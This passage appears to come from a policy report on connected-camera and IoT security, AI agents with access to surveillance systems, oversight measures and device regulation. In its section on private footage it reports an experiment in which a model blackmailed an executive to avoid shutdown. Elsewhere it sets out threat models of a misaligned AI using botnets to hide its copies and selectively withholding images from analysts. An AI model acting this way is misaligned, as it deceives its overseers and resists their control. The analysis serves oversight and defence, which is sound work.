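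Running a finished model is more realistic. If every group of 15 TV boxes ran a 26-billion-parameter model as fast as the group in Anthropic's experiment, two million boxes would make about 133,000 groups and together produce about 52,000 tokens a second. That could be enough for a huge number of small, separate jobs, such as sorting short texts. It would be much less useful for working out a long plan, because adding more groups wouldn't make any single group faster.

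At the same share per box, a model with a trillion parameters would need a chain of about 577 boxes. If each box is online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 boxes in a small group are available at once 86% of the time, but all 577 only 0.3% of the time. Spare boxes could replace those that are offline, but this would require even more copying between homes.

A single device can run only a tiny model. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was one informal test, but it fits Zhou and Freeman's finding that small models make mistakes when they combine several steps.

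The devices' connections are also worth much more than their processors. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 40 of them cost $1,920 a day, or about a tenth of a cent for each device in the botnet. A relay may have earned 90 cents a day, roughly 900 times as much. Two million relays would bring the price down, but an AI system that needed computing power would probably still get more of it by selling connections and using the money to rent AI chips.

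Criminals who want computing power from a camera system can use the computer that manages the cameras rather than the cameras themselves. Huntress' *GeoVision Camera Software Abused to Deploy XMRig Cryptominer* describes how intruders at 13 organisations exploited camera software exposed to the internet, tried to turn off the security software and set the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Markovic (2026) reports in *Unpatched GeoVision camera software gave cryptojackers a side door into 13 organizations* that they probably got in through one of three known flaws. Thirteen office computers are no use for training a large model, but each one may be connected to the rest of an organisation.

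### A way to other computers

Huntress, a company that monitors customers' networks for intruders, had found a similar problem a few weeks earlier. *Compromised camera management software gives attackers a way into corporate networks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Huntress traced several break-ins in September and October 2026 to a camera management program. The analysts could not say with confidence which company made the program. They found no logs from it, so they couldn't tell how the intruders got in.

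Missing logs make camera systems more attractive. Companies usually install security software on laptops and servers, but cameras often can't run it, and they may be managed by different staff from those who manage the computers.

In March 2025, the consultancy S-RM described an attack in which a criminal group called Akira used a webcam to get past a company's security software. Akira was already inside the company's network and tried to run ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but the software stopped it. The group then ran the ransomware from the webcam, which had no such protection, and locked files across the network. Akira had entered the network by another route, although news reports sometimes describe the webcam as the way in.

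A camera network is much less useful to an intruder when it is well separated from other systems. Cloudflare said the hackers who got into its cameras through Verkada in 2021 did not reach any customer data or production systems. Homes seldom have such separation. Censys found more than 17,000 internet-facing IoT devices with a feature that can help an intruder move from one device to the rest of a home network.

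These cases prove that intruders can reach other computers through cameras, but not that this is common. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of break-ins that pass through a camera system. A stolen password for an ordinary work account may well be an easier way in, and it would also let the intruder read the account holder's email.

### Threats and private footage

Documented extortion through home cameras is rarer than many people assume. The US Federal Trade Commission said in 2023 that poor security at Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, had let hackers into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. Some of the hackers used the cameras' loudspeakers to insult children and to threaten one family with physical harm unless it paid a ransom. The ransom threat didn't depend on embarrassing footage.

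Selling the footage seems to be more common, but not very profitable. According to the South Korean police, two of the suspects arrested in November 2025 had hacked about 63,000 and 70,000 cameras. They made 1,193 sexual videos from the footage and sold them for about $36,000 in total, or 27 cents per camera. Fewer than one camera in a hundred seems to have yielded anything they could sell. These figures don't measure the harm to the people in the videos, which could be severe.

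Other criminals have earned more by only pretending to have footage. In a 2019 study, Paquet-Clouston and colleagues traced at least $1.3 million in payments over 11 months to emails that threatened to publish sexual videos. The senders typically had no video, only an old password from a data leak that made the threat look real. An AI system could bluff in the same way, or generate a fake video, without hacking any cameras.

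The most relevant evidence about AI systems comes from a 2025 experiment that also involved no cameras. Anthropic researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email, where the models could read that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, so the figure doesn't predict how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But the experiment shows that a model can identify a secret as a means of avoiding shutdown.

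Blackmail becomes riskier with each victim. If each has a 20% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 89%. An AI system trying to stay hidden would therefore have reason to threaten very few people. It would need footage of those particular people, so footage from a thousand random living rooms would be little help.

### Blinding and deceiving the people who watch

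Hackers have disabled camera systems, sometimes unintentionally. In January 2017, eight days before Donald Trump's inauguration, police in Washington discovered that ransomware had infected 123 of the 187 recorders behind the city's surveillance cameras. The affected cameras recorded nothing for about three days. American prosecutors later charged two Romanians, who were apparently using the machines to send ransomware to other people and had no interest in the inauguration.

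Antoniuk reports that CERT-UA warned about intruders who changed settings on Dahua cameras in Ukraine. This is weak evidence that the intruders deliberately blinded the cameras, because changing a setting doesn't necessarily interrupt the picture.

The precedent for faking industrial readings is stronger than the one for faking video. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant while replaying readings recorded during normal operation, so operators saw nothing wrong. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, needed detailed knowledge of the plant. In 2013, the security researcher Craig Heffner demonstrated that an intruder could freeze the picture a guard sees from a camera.

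The idea that an AI system would show guards a convincing false live video remains conjecture. Video generators make such footage easier to produce, but the system would still have to control the feed and keep it consistent with other cameras, door records and what anyone walking past would see. Blinding a camera takes much less preparation, but an attentive guard would suspect that something was wrong.

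### Which uses would help an AI avoid shutdown?

If a misaligned AI system is still running on its developers' servers, they can turn it off from inside the building, so flooding their website with traffic would barely slow them down. A flood large enough to cut off the data centre would also cut the system off from the internet. Access to the developers' internal network would matter far more, because staff use it to discuss problems with a model and to control the machines it runs on. A camera system is only one possible route into that network, and a laboratory can block it by keeping its cameras on a separate network.

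Relays become more valuable to an AI system once it has copies elsewhere, because they could hide where those copies run and earn money to pay for more computers. The system would then depend on control servers that police can seize, as they did in March. However, the relay networks returned quickly, which suggests that one seizure might not be enough to stop them.

Most of the other uses look like a nuisance by comparison. Mining cryptocurrency on office computers earns little money and attracts attention, and running models on TV boxes is too slow to be worth much while faster chips can be rented. Traffic floods could still give the system some influence over an unprepared hospital or stock exchange, by making threats to disrupt services credible. Pressuring one well-chosen person could achieve more than any of these, but the system would first have to know whom to threaten and what that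 person feared. It would be more likely to learn both from email than from a camera.

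## Would an AI need to break in at all?

An AI often wouldn't need to break in, because many owners now connect AI to their sensors themselves. Police use it to search number-plate records, businesses use it to monitor their cameras, and the US military uses it to pick out possible targets in drone video. Open cameras and commercially available satellite images don't require a break-in either, but an owner can give an AI much more, such as archived footage, the location of every camera and sometimes the controls. Once an owner has given an AI system access, protection depends on how trustworthy the model is and how limited its permissions are.

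### Cameras and door locks

Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can operate Agent DVR, a program for managing security cameras. According to iSpyConnect's *Integrations*, an assistant can look through recordings, take live snapshots and read the list of alerts. With further permissions, it can switch cameras off, turn on face recognition, point movable cameras and set up rules, such as telling the owner when a particular person comes to the door. It can't delete recordings or add devices.

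Some commercial products let AI agents operate security equipment. Rhombus, which sells cameras, door locks and sensors to organisations, advertises that AI agents can automate its entire platform through about 900 functions. Zapier's *Rhombus MCP* lists actions that include unlocking a door and sharing a live video stream. The camera company Avigilon has been more restrictive. Its *Alta Video MCP connection* (2026) describes a link that lets an AI tool answer questions about how to use the company's software, but not run reports, add users or change settings.

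Verkada, the company whose cameras hackers accessed in 2021, sells a system that can act without waiting for a person. Security Management's *Risk vs. Reward* explains that an earlier version played a recorded warning to intruders. If an intruder ignores the warning, the new version can decide what to do next, such as composing a message that mentions the intruder's black backpack, setting off an alarm or notifying the police. Verkada now has more than 30,000 customers, five times as many as around the time of the hack.

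### Police networks and control rooms

The American company Flock Safety has more than 120,000 roadside cameras in 49 states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network*. The cameras photograph every passing vehicle, and Flock's software reads the number plates, compares them with lists of wanted vehicles and alerts the police to matches. Officers can also search using descriptions in ordinary words. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found hundreds of searches for people, including one for a "person on skateboard".

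Flock's newer Night Shift tool handles longer tasks. According to Flock Safety's *Amplified Intelligence*, it searches several databases, matches records from different areas and suggests next steps to investigators, while officers make the decisions. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Police1 that a human can recreate everything the tool does. If so, the tool would be much easier to check.

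In city control rooms, AI mostly directs people's attention. The Fairfax County Police Department's *Real Time Crime Center Expands AI Powered Emergency Response Capabilities* (2026) describes software that picks out certain incidents from emergency calls and alerts staff, who can send a drone while the dispatcher is still on the phone. Axon, a police equipment maker, sells software that monitors live video and raises alerts, which operators can check on nearby cameras, according to *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026). Stanford CodeX's *Charley Moore* (2026) describes another Axon product, which combines fixed cameras, body cameras and drones in a single view.

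Combining sensors in this way also concentrates the risk. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), which oversees the Californian city's police, warned that new proposals would put all the department's number-plate readers, fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones on Flock's platform. An AI tool with broad permissions on that platform could use all of them through one account.

### Maven and satellite intelligence

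The US military's Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. The software then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and a person can order the strike on the same screen. Analysts can use large language models to question the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

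*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September. A Pentagon official credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran war, or about 340 a day. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes how it is expanding into supplies, troop readiness and budgets. An AI model with access to all of this would have information on both what the military can see and what it can do.

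The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, has more pictures than its staff can look at. Its director told Congress that its volume of data would more than triple by 2032 (Bredenkamp, 2026, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*). An NGA admiral said at a conference in June 2026 that analysts run image recognition first, and that it helps them decide which pictures to look at, according to MeriTalk.

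The agency also circulates some intelligence that no person has worked on. *‘No human hands’* (Breaking Defense, June 2025) reported that it labels these products as machine-generated. In *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Bredenkamp promised that people would remain involved in "decisions that matter the most".

An AI system that chooses which pictures people see can influence their decisions without making any itself. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 pictures a day and passes 200 to analysts, but deliberately holds back five important ones. Checking all 200 would reveal nothing wrong. If the analysts also checked 100 of the rejected pictures at random, they would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one of the five. If this happened every day, the chance of finding at least one within a month would be about 78%. Random checks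 of what an AI system leaves out are therefore useful for catching repeated deception, but are unlikely to catch a single well-timed one.

### When the user has a valid login

The best evidence of what can go wrong with authorised access involves human users. The Institute for Justice, a law firm suing over number-plate cameras, lists more than 100 incidents in *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), including stalking and wrongful stops. In an Associated Press article, Rankin and Lauer (2026) cite a Washington Post count of nearly 50 cases in which police officers were charged with or accused of misusing the cameras. Many of the officers had allegedly tracked partners, former partners or relatives.

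Better device security would not have stopped these officers, because they were allowed to use the system. It also would not stop a misaligned AI system that had an officer's permissions. The cases show that a valid login is weak evidence of the user's purpose, though they don't show that an AI system would misuse its permissions.

AI could make such misuse much more widespread. A dishonest officer usually affects one department, but a company may supply the same model to thousands of departments. If training had given that model an unintended goal, every customer would have the problem at once, much as every Verkada customer depended on the same support server.

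### Is granted access easier to control?

There are good reasons to prefer an AI system that has permission over one that has broken in. The owner knows it is there and can record what it does, limit what it reaches and withdraw its access. Many of the models inside these products are also narrow. A number-plate reader turns a picture into letters and numbers, and does not make plans or look for anything else.

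That argument is strong for number-plate readers but weaker for the software that now operates them. In NVIDIA's *Transform Video Into Instantly Searchable, Actionable Intelligence with AI Agents and Skills*, the general-purpose coding agent Codex sets up a video search system, and another agent, OpenClaw, uses it. Given three ten-minute warehouse videos, OpenClaw chose the tools it needed and reported where workers had climbed ladders in hard hats and safety vests. This was a short demonstration by a company that sells the chips, so it is weak evidence of reliability. But the agent could plan its own steps, which a narrow recognition model can't do.

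Claude and ChatGPT can operate Agent DVR in a similar way, and Maven offers assistants based on language models. In these products, a general model uses narrow models as tools. The general model could have harmful goals even though its tools are narrow.

When camera owners ask an AI system to search their cameras, they also provide the computing power, which an intruder would have to find elsewhere. NVIDIA reports that one H100 chip can process 33 live video streams for searching. At that rate, an intruder would need about 1,200 H100s to search the 40,000 open cameras that Bitsight found.

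Withdrawing an AI's access can be difficult. Rules that an assistant creates in Agent DVR keep running after the assistant disconnects, although the owner can see them all in one list and delete them. In the military case, CSIS reports that President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude, which had powered Maven's language tools. The dispute was over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, not a safety failure. A senior Pentagon official said that turning on other models had not been easy, because connecting classified systems takes a lot of work. Officials could presumably have cut Claude off sooner, but they would have lost Maven's language tools.

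### Fewer permissions

The simplest safeguard is to give the AI only the access its job requires. An assistant that reports deliveries needs one door camera for a few hours a day, not the building's full archive or its locks. Owners can also start with a low-stakes task. A lawyer quoted in *Risk vs. Reward* recommends beginning with an agent that has few tools and no access to very sensitive data, so that staff can learn how to respond when something goes wrong.

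Separating viewing from control limits the damage further. When an assistant connects to Agent DVR through iSpyConnect's cloud service, the owner grants separate permissions for viewing, control and rule-making. The documentation doesn't describe the same choice for connections within the owner's network. Those connections are on by default and need no login unless the owner requires one, so a cautious owner would require a login or turn them off.

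An assistant that can only view footage can learn a great deal from it. The risk grows if the assistant can also send email or share video, because it could pass on what it sees, so permission to send footage should be separate from permission to watch it. iSpyConnect's separation is a real product feature, but the company reports no test of how well it contains a model trying to get around it.

### Logs that someone reads

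Flock's customers provide the most evidence about logging. Flock's Audit Assistance tool flags unusual searches, and several departments say that audits exposed misuse. Rankin and Lauer report that police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after the tool revealed misuse. The sheriff of Bibb County, also in Georgia, credited the tool with uncovering misuse by three former deputies (Kantra, 2026, *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*).

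These cases show that people who misuse the system can be caught through its logs, but not that most of them are. Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out that nobody knows how many officers misuse it. In Florida, a deputy allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. The searches were in the department's audit data, but it was local reporters who noticed the pattern, according to the Institute for Justice (2026).

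Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, argues in Security Management's *Clocking Flock* that officers behave differently if they know someone reads the logs. A misaligned AI system might be harder to deter, and it could produce far more log entries. If an agent ran 2,000 searches a day and a supervisor spent two minutes on each, checking one day's searches would take about 67 hours. Software would have to do some of the checking, and preferably it would not depend on the same model as the agent.

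The log also has to be out of the AI system's reach and complete enough to be useful. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, from HaveIBeenFlocked, a site that campaigns against the cameras, quotes a police reply saying that Flock's network logs stopped including number plates and officers' names in December 2025. Another article from the site, *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* (2026), reports that accounts linked to Flock searched one police department's cameras more than 1,000 times in 2025. For one of these accounts, the department's copy of the log did not show who had searched or why. If a company supplies both the AI and the log, its customers need a full copy that the company can't edit.

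### Approval before a sensitive search

An approval step can prevent misuse that a log would only reveal afterwards. But the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that when Flock's system made an early attempt at asking officers for a reason, it accepted "hehehe". A language model could write a much more convincing reason for any search, so whoever approves the search should check the reason against records that the model did not write.

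Flock will soon require a case code for each search, with automatic review of emergency exceptions. That should stop the laziest misuse, but a real case code doesn't prove that the search is relevant to the case. An Institute for Justice lawyer told Rankin and Lauer that searches should require a warrant from a judge. Warrants would be a much stronger check, but getting one for every search would probably be too slow.

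People may also tire of approving requests. Claude's desktop app asks permission the first time it uses each Agent DVR tool, and iSpyConnect instructs users to choose "Always allow" to stop the prompts. People might pay more attention if prompts were reserved for actions such as unlocking a door or following a named person.

Intelligence agencies have the same problem on a larger scale. In USGIF's *Mission Focus*, a July 2026 event report from an American geospatial intelligence association, speakers suggested that one analyst could oversee a thousand or more automated processes at once. In an eight-hour shift, the analyst would have at most 29 seconds for each. A manager at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that AI already produces far more detections than analysts can check, and proposed using a second model to check the first. The second model could catch many ordinary mistakes,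 but two models with similar training might share a flaw.

### Keeping the sensors running without AI

An owner who can't manage without an AI system may hesitate to switch it off when it behaves strangely. Small camera systems can keep recording without an AI assistant, so switching the assistant off can be simple. Doing without Maven would be much harder. It has replaced between six and ten older systems, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Defense One. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war, CSIS reports. Returning to the old method would require the old systems and far more trained staff.

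The Pentagon has responded by no longer relying on a single AI supplier. This protects it if a supplier withdraws or one model proves untrustworthy, but not if several models share a fault. It also needs to be able to do its most important work without a language model, and to practice this regularly.

A museum or city that wants to be able to turn off the AI watching its cameras needs to keep enough screens and trained staff for the most important ones, even while the AI seems to be working well. Otherwise, the people who take over may notice a crime too late. When thieves robbed the Louvre in October 2025, a camera recorded them, but the control room had too few screens to show every live feed. Guards took up to eight minutes to switch to the right one, and the thieves escaped about 30 seconds before the police arrived.

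## Do rules on manufacturers make devices safer?

Few owners can judge how easily strangers could break into their cameras, and limiting what an AI system may do with those cameras doesn't keep strangers out. Several governments have therefore put duties on the companies that make and sell connected devices. These rules have changed what some manufacturers do and should stop most new products from shipping with the shared factory passwords that Mirai relied on. But nobody has published evidence that intruders take over fewer devices as a result, and most of the rules do little for devices people already own.

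### Why the market undersupplies security

Suppose two cameras look identical on a shopping website. One costs $30, and the other costs $33 because its maker pays for testing and several years of updates. Buyers who can't see the difference will choose the cheaper one, and the careful maker will lose sales until it drops the testing and updates. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of used cars. *IDIoT* (2017), a paper on securing household devices, argues that manufacturers typically can't recover the cost of better security because it doesn't help them sell consumer products.

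Better information for buyers would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the cheaper camera causes an average of $1 of harm to its owner and $5 to strangers, for example by joining a botnet that floods a website. A fully informed buyer still wouldn't pay an extra $3 for a safer camera to avoid $1 of harm, although the $3 would prevent $6 of harm in total. The botnet's victims have no say in the sale. Information should help more against spying, which harms the owner directly.

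A UK government report made a similar case against letting the industry regulate itself, according to *Ask the Experts* (2020), a study of security labels. The report recommended that the law ban default passwords and require manufacturers to accept reports of flaws and provide security updates. The first two recommendations became British law, but the third did so only in a much weaker form.

### Britain's password ban

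The British rules took effect on 29 April 2024. *Regulations*, the government's guidance for businesses, lists three requirements. Manufacturers may not use universal or easily guessable default passwords, and they must publish how to report security problems and the minimum period for which they will provide updates. Importers and retailers have duties too. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to £10 million or 4% of their worldwide revenue.

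California's ban on default passwords took effect in 2020, before Britain's. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The UK Bans Default Passwords* that such laws help people everywhere, because a manufacturer may find it easier to sell one secure version of a camera worldwide than to make a separate one for Britain.

The ban blocks Mirai's original method on new devices, because a list of factory passwords is useless if each camera has its own. It doesn't stop an owner or installer from choosing a weak password afterwards, and it does little about software flaws or break-ins at cloud services. Manufacturers have to announce how long they will provide updates, but the period can be short. Equipment sold only to businesses can fall outside the rules.

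Australia now has the same three requirements. Pascoe, Cheung and Tjeuw (2026), in *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*, report that market awareness of them has been mixed. Comparitech's *Smart devices* found laws specific to smart device security in only 34 of the 178 countries it examined.

### The European Union's broader rules

Since 1 August 2025, EU security requirements for radio equipment have covered most internet-connected devices with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. These devices must not harm the network or misuse its resources, and they must protect personal data. These requirements address botnets more directly than a ban on default passwords does. However, they don't cover cameras that connect only by cable, as many professional surveillance cameras do.

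The Cyber Resilience Act covers wired devices and software as well, but most of its duties don't apply until December 2027. It requires products to have secure default settings and suitable protection against unauthorised access. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of security advice for consumers, points out that the act doesn't mention passwords directly.

The act's rules on updates may matter more, because they deal with known flaws that nobody fixes. Manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years, although *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (2025) finds the wording vague enough to allow shorter periods in some cases. Updates should be automatic where suitable, and owners must be able to opt out. Manufacturers must also distribute updates securely, which is meant to prevent break-ins like the one that reportedly helped Aisuru grow.

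Even a well-designed update rule stops helping once a device outlives its support period. *IDIoT* notes that simple devices such as switches and sensors may do so, and may sometimes outlive the company that made them. It also warns that a support requirement could encourage manufacturers to make their products obsolete sooner.

One part of the act is already in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that intruders are exploiting a flaw in their products. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), they must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours of finding out, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines.

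This reporting duty also covers products already on the market (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*), so it could help the authorities notice an attack on old cameras sooner. But a manufacturer that never looks for break-ins may have little to report. The reporting platform went live in September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*), so it is too early to judge the results.

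### America's voluntary label

The United States has chosen to inform buyers. In March 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for wireless consumer devices. The safety-testing company UL Solutions agreed to lead the programme but withdrew in December 2025, during an investigation into its ties to China. Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, had criticised the investigation and argued that the FCC could simply require UL to test products outside China.

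In April 2026, the FCC chose an industry group, the ioXt Alliance, as the new leader of its labelling programme, but the details of how it would work were not yet final (FCC, 2026). Two years after its creation, the label had therefore done little to help anyone choose a camera.

A label could help buyers who care about their own privacy. *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025) suggests that people might pay more for secure devices if they could easily identify them. That would help the maker of the $33 camera, but a label wouldn't give buyers a reason to pay to protect strangers. Manufacturers with the worst products can also leave the label off.

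### Have the rules worked?

DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's science and technology department, gives a rough picture of the British market before the password ban. It surveyed 33 manufacturers between November 2023 and April 2024. Of these, 52% already met the password requirement for all their products, 58% had a public contact for security problems and 27% published an update period. The true figures were probably lower, because some of the 394 manufacturers identified for the study refused to take part for fear of the consequences of admitting that they didn't comply. A separate check of public information about 70 companies found evidence of a security contact for only about a third.

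The longest series of measurements covers one of the three requirements, that manufacturers give security researchers a way to report flaws. Researchers at the consultancy Copper Horse have checked each year since 2018 whether makers of popular connected devices do this. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) report in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* that the share that did rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 40.5% in 2025.

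The largest annual rise, from 24.0% to 35.6%, came in 2024, when the British law took effect. But the researchers had greatly expanded their list of companies in 2023, which made that year's figure unusually low, so the rise is not strong evidence that the law worked. From 2022 to 2024, the share rose by about 4.2 percentage points a year, almost the same as the 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022.

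British law seems to have changed what manufacturers publish, even if its effect on the overall trend is unclear. It requires companies to say when they will respond to reports of security flaws, and the share of manufacturers that had a reporting policy and also gave a timetable more than doubled in 2024. Some of the new policies mention the law by name.

At the British retailers that Panesar and colleagues checked, the share of popular device manufacturers with a reporting policy also rose, from 73% in 2024 to 86% in 2025. In the United States, which has no similar national law, it rose from 45% to 77%. American buyers may have benefited from changes that manufacturers made for Britain. A change in method may also have raised the American figure, because the researchers checked 29 manufacturers at Walmart in 2024 but only the top 15 in 2025, and the most popular brands may be more likely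 to have a policy.

A reporting policy is also a poor measure of how secure a camera is. The kitchen appliance brand Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. Only 33% of companies that mainly make security products, which presumably include many camera makers, had a policy, compared with 81% of makers of Wi-Fi and networking equipment.

There is less evidence about passwords. *Am I Just Dumb?* cites an earlier survey in which 4.7% of 170 devices had a default password in their documentation. Manuals may leave out passwords that exist, so the true share could be higher. The researchers found no shared default password on any of the six devices in their own sample. The one camera had its local account switched off until the owner created a password. These results suggest that default passwords are now uncommon on well-known brands, but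 they do not show whether the law is the reason.

Britain's regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), could provide much better evidence. According to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*, OPSS completed more than 100 assessments of connected products and checked over 200 reporting policies in a year, but the report doesn't give the share that passed. It does give results for toughened glass, where all 28 manufacturers inspected initially failed to provide proper paperwork and OPSS issued nine notices prohibiting sales.

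OPSS published no enforcement action under the connected-device rules between April 2025 and March 2026. It says it helps companies correct problems and is gathering evidence for future enforcement, so some companies may have improved without a formal notice. Still, manufacturers have seen little reason to fear a large fine for ignoring the rules.

The most useful study would compare the share of devices that intruders control among models sold before and after the ban, but no such study is public. Comparing Britain with other countries would be less reliable, because if Schneier is right, the ban has improved devices elsewhere too. The apparent growth of botnets worldwide since 2024 doesn't show that the British law failed, since Britain has only a small share of the world's devices and many of the newer targets are cheap TV boxes.

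### Bans on particular makers

Some governments restrict equipment according to who makes it. The main American restrictions on cameras concern the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua. Their equipment is on the FCC's Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC stopped approving their new models in November 2022 but allowed companies to keep importing and selling models it had already approved.

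The FCC restricted those older models in June 2026, arguing mainly that the companies are subject to the influence of a foreign adversary. Many American analysts point to a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to help state intelligence services. A strong password doesn't stop a manufacturer from using its own access to a camera, so ordinary security rules don't address this risk. The FCC also agreed with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, that the older models are often functionally identical to the newer ones it had already banned.

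For Hikvision and Dahua, the June order applies only to cameras for uses such as public safety, government buildings and national security, according to the FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026). This is much narrower than the ban on importing virtually all equipment from the listed companies that FDD (2026) describes. The part about critical infrastructure is on hold until the FCC defines the term. Shops can still sell approved Hikvision models to households, but these are older designs because the FCC has approved no new ones since 2022.

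Dahua argued that the FCC was exceeding its legal authority and would harm American distributors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Manufacturer Says FCC Lacks Authority to Expand Import Bans* (2025). One small security company told the FCC that all its revenue came from Hikvision products and that it had $28,000 of them in stock. The FCC decided that national security outweighed such losses. Hikvision is challenging the underlying rules in court.

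A more basic objection is that cameras of every make can be exposed. Verkada, which suffered the 2021 break-in, is American, and so are Cisco and Netgear, whose outdated routers made up most of the KV Botnet. Zukas found that Hikvision cameras were much less likely to be open to anyone than some cheap recorders. Most of the cameras CameraSwarm hit were made by Dahua, but it got in mainly through weak passwords.

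This objection doesn't defeat the argument about foreign governments, but it matters a great deal when the threat is a misaligned AI system. Such a system would usually have no special access to a Chinese manufacturer's servers, and it could exploit a badly secured camera from any country. A city that replaces its Hikvision cameras with another brand but keeps the same weak passwords gains almost no protection against such a system.

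The bans also leave most existing cameras in place, and the June order doesn't stop anyone from using equipment they have already bought. SecurityInfoWatch's *FCC Clears Luminys Equipment, Ends National Security Review* reports that Dahua's American subsidiary closed at the end of 2025. The closure may make it harder for American owners to get help with their cameras. Some governments have gone further by removing devices from their own buildings. Australia began doing this in 2023, after a senator counted more than 900 Hikvision and Dahua devices at government sites.

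### How long old devices last

Rules on new products take effect only as fast as people replace their old ones. If owners replace a tenth of the remaining old devices each year, 90% of the original stock is still in use after one year, 81% after two, and about 59% after five.

| Share replaced each year | Old stock left after 5 years | Old stock left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
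| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

If a tenth of devices go out of use each year, about three-quarters of those that Britons owned when the password ban began would still be in use in December 2026. In the EU, 59% of the devices in use in December 2027 would still be in use at the end of 2032. New purchases will make old devices a smaller share of the total without reducing the number of old devices that an intruder can use.

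The laws also differ in whether they cover existing stock. The British law applied to everything that shops were still selling, and manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that they might have to scrap stock. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties apply only to products that manufacturers or importers first supply to the EU market after the deadline, so shops can keep selling older stock. The EU approach wastes fewer products but makes the delay longer.

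### Imports outside the rules

Some new devices will not comply with the rules either. DSIT's researchers found that 88% of the brands they identified were available on online marketplaces, where the seller may be a small company in another country. When a household orders directly from one, there may be no British importer or shop for the regulator to hold responsible. *IDIoT* warned in 2017 that enforcing rules across borders would be difficult and expensive.

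It is sometimes hard to tell who made a device. On Walmart's website, Panesar and colleagues found a vehicle tracker with no brand name. Another connected device carried the brand Teewix, whose website seemed to sell only trousers. A researcher who found a flaw in either device would have struggled to report it. Of the 68 manufacturers that Panesar and colleagues added to their list in 2025, only 16 had a policy for reporting flaws.

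Cheap imports could limit what the rules achieve even after the old devices have gone. Suppose one in five new devices does not comply, and a tenth of the remaining old devices are replaced each year. After five years, 59 of every 100 devices would be old and about eight of the 41 replacements would not comply, leaving about 67 without the new protections. That number would fall towards 20 over time, but no lower. The one-in-five figure is an assumption, as no reliable estimate exists.

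Regulators are trying to make marketplaces take more responsibility. A British law passed in 2025 lets the government give them new duties. OPSS has persuaded platforms to remove tens of thousands of potentially unsafe baby products, but it reports no comparable removal of insecure cameras or TV boxes. In the United States, FCC rules would treat listing an unauthorised device as marketing it, and would require marketplaces to display each certified device's FCC identification number. That would help buyers and inspectors check a product, though a dishonest seller could copy the number from another product. It also wouldn't guarantee that the device was secure, because FCC certification has traditionally dealt mainly with radio interference.

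## What works for devices already installed?

Rules on new products do little for the cameras, routers and TV boxes that people already own. Owners can secure these devices, internet providers can cut off infected ones, and governments can search for weak ones or seize the servers that control them. The evidence is best for internet providers cutting off infected devices. In a randomised experiment with customers who had a Mirai infection, 92% of those whose provider cut off their connection were free of the infection within two weeks, compared with 74% of those who were not contacted. Email warnings made no measurable difference.

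### What owners can do

The CameraSwarm operator's records give a rough idea of which precautions matter most. Strong passwords could have prevented up to 85% of the break-ins, and updates up to 13%. Taking the cameras off the open internet could have prevented up to 98%, assuming the operator had no other way to reach them.

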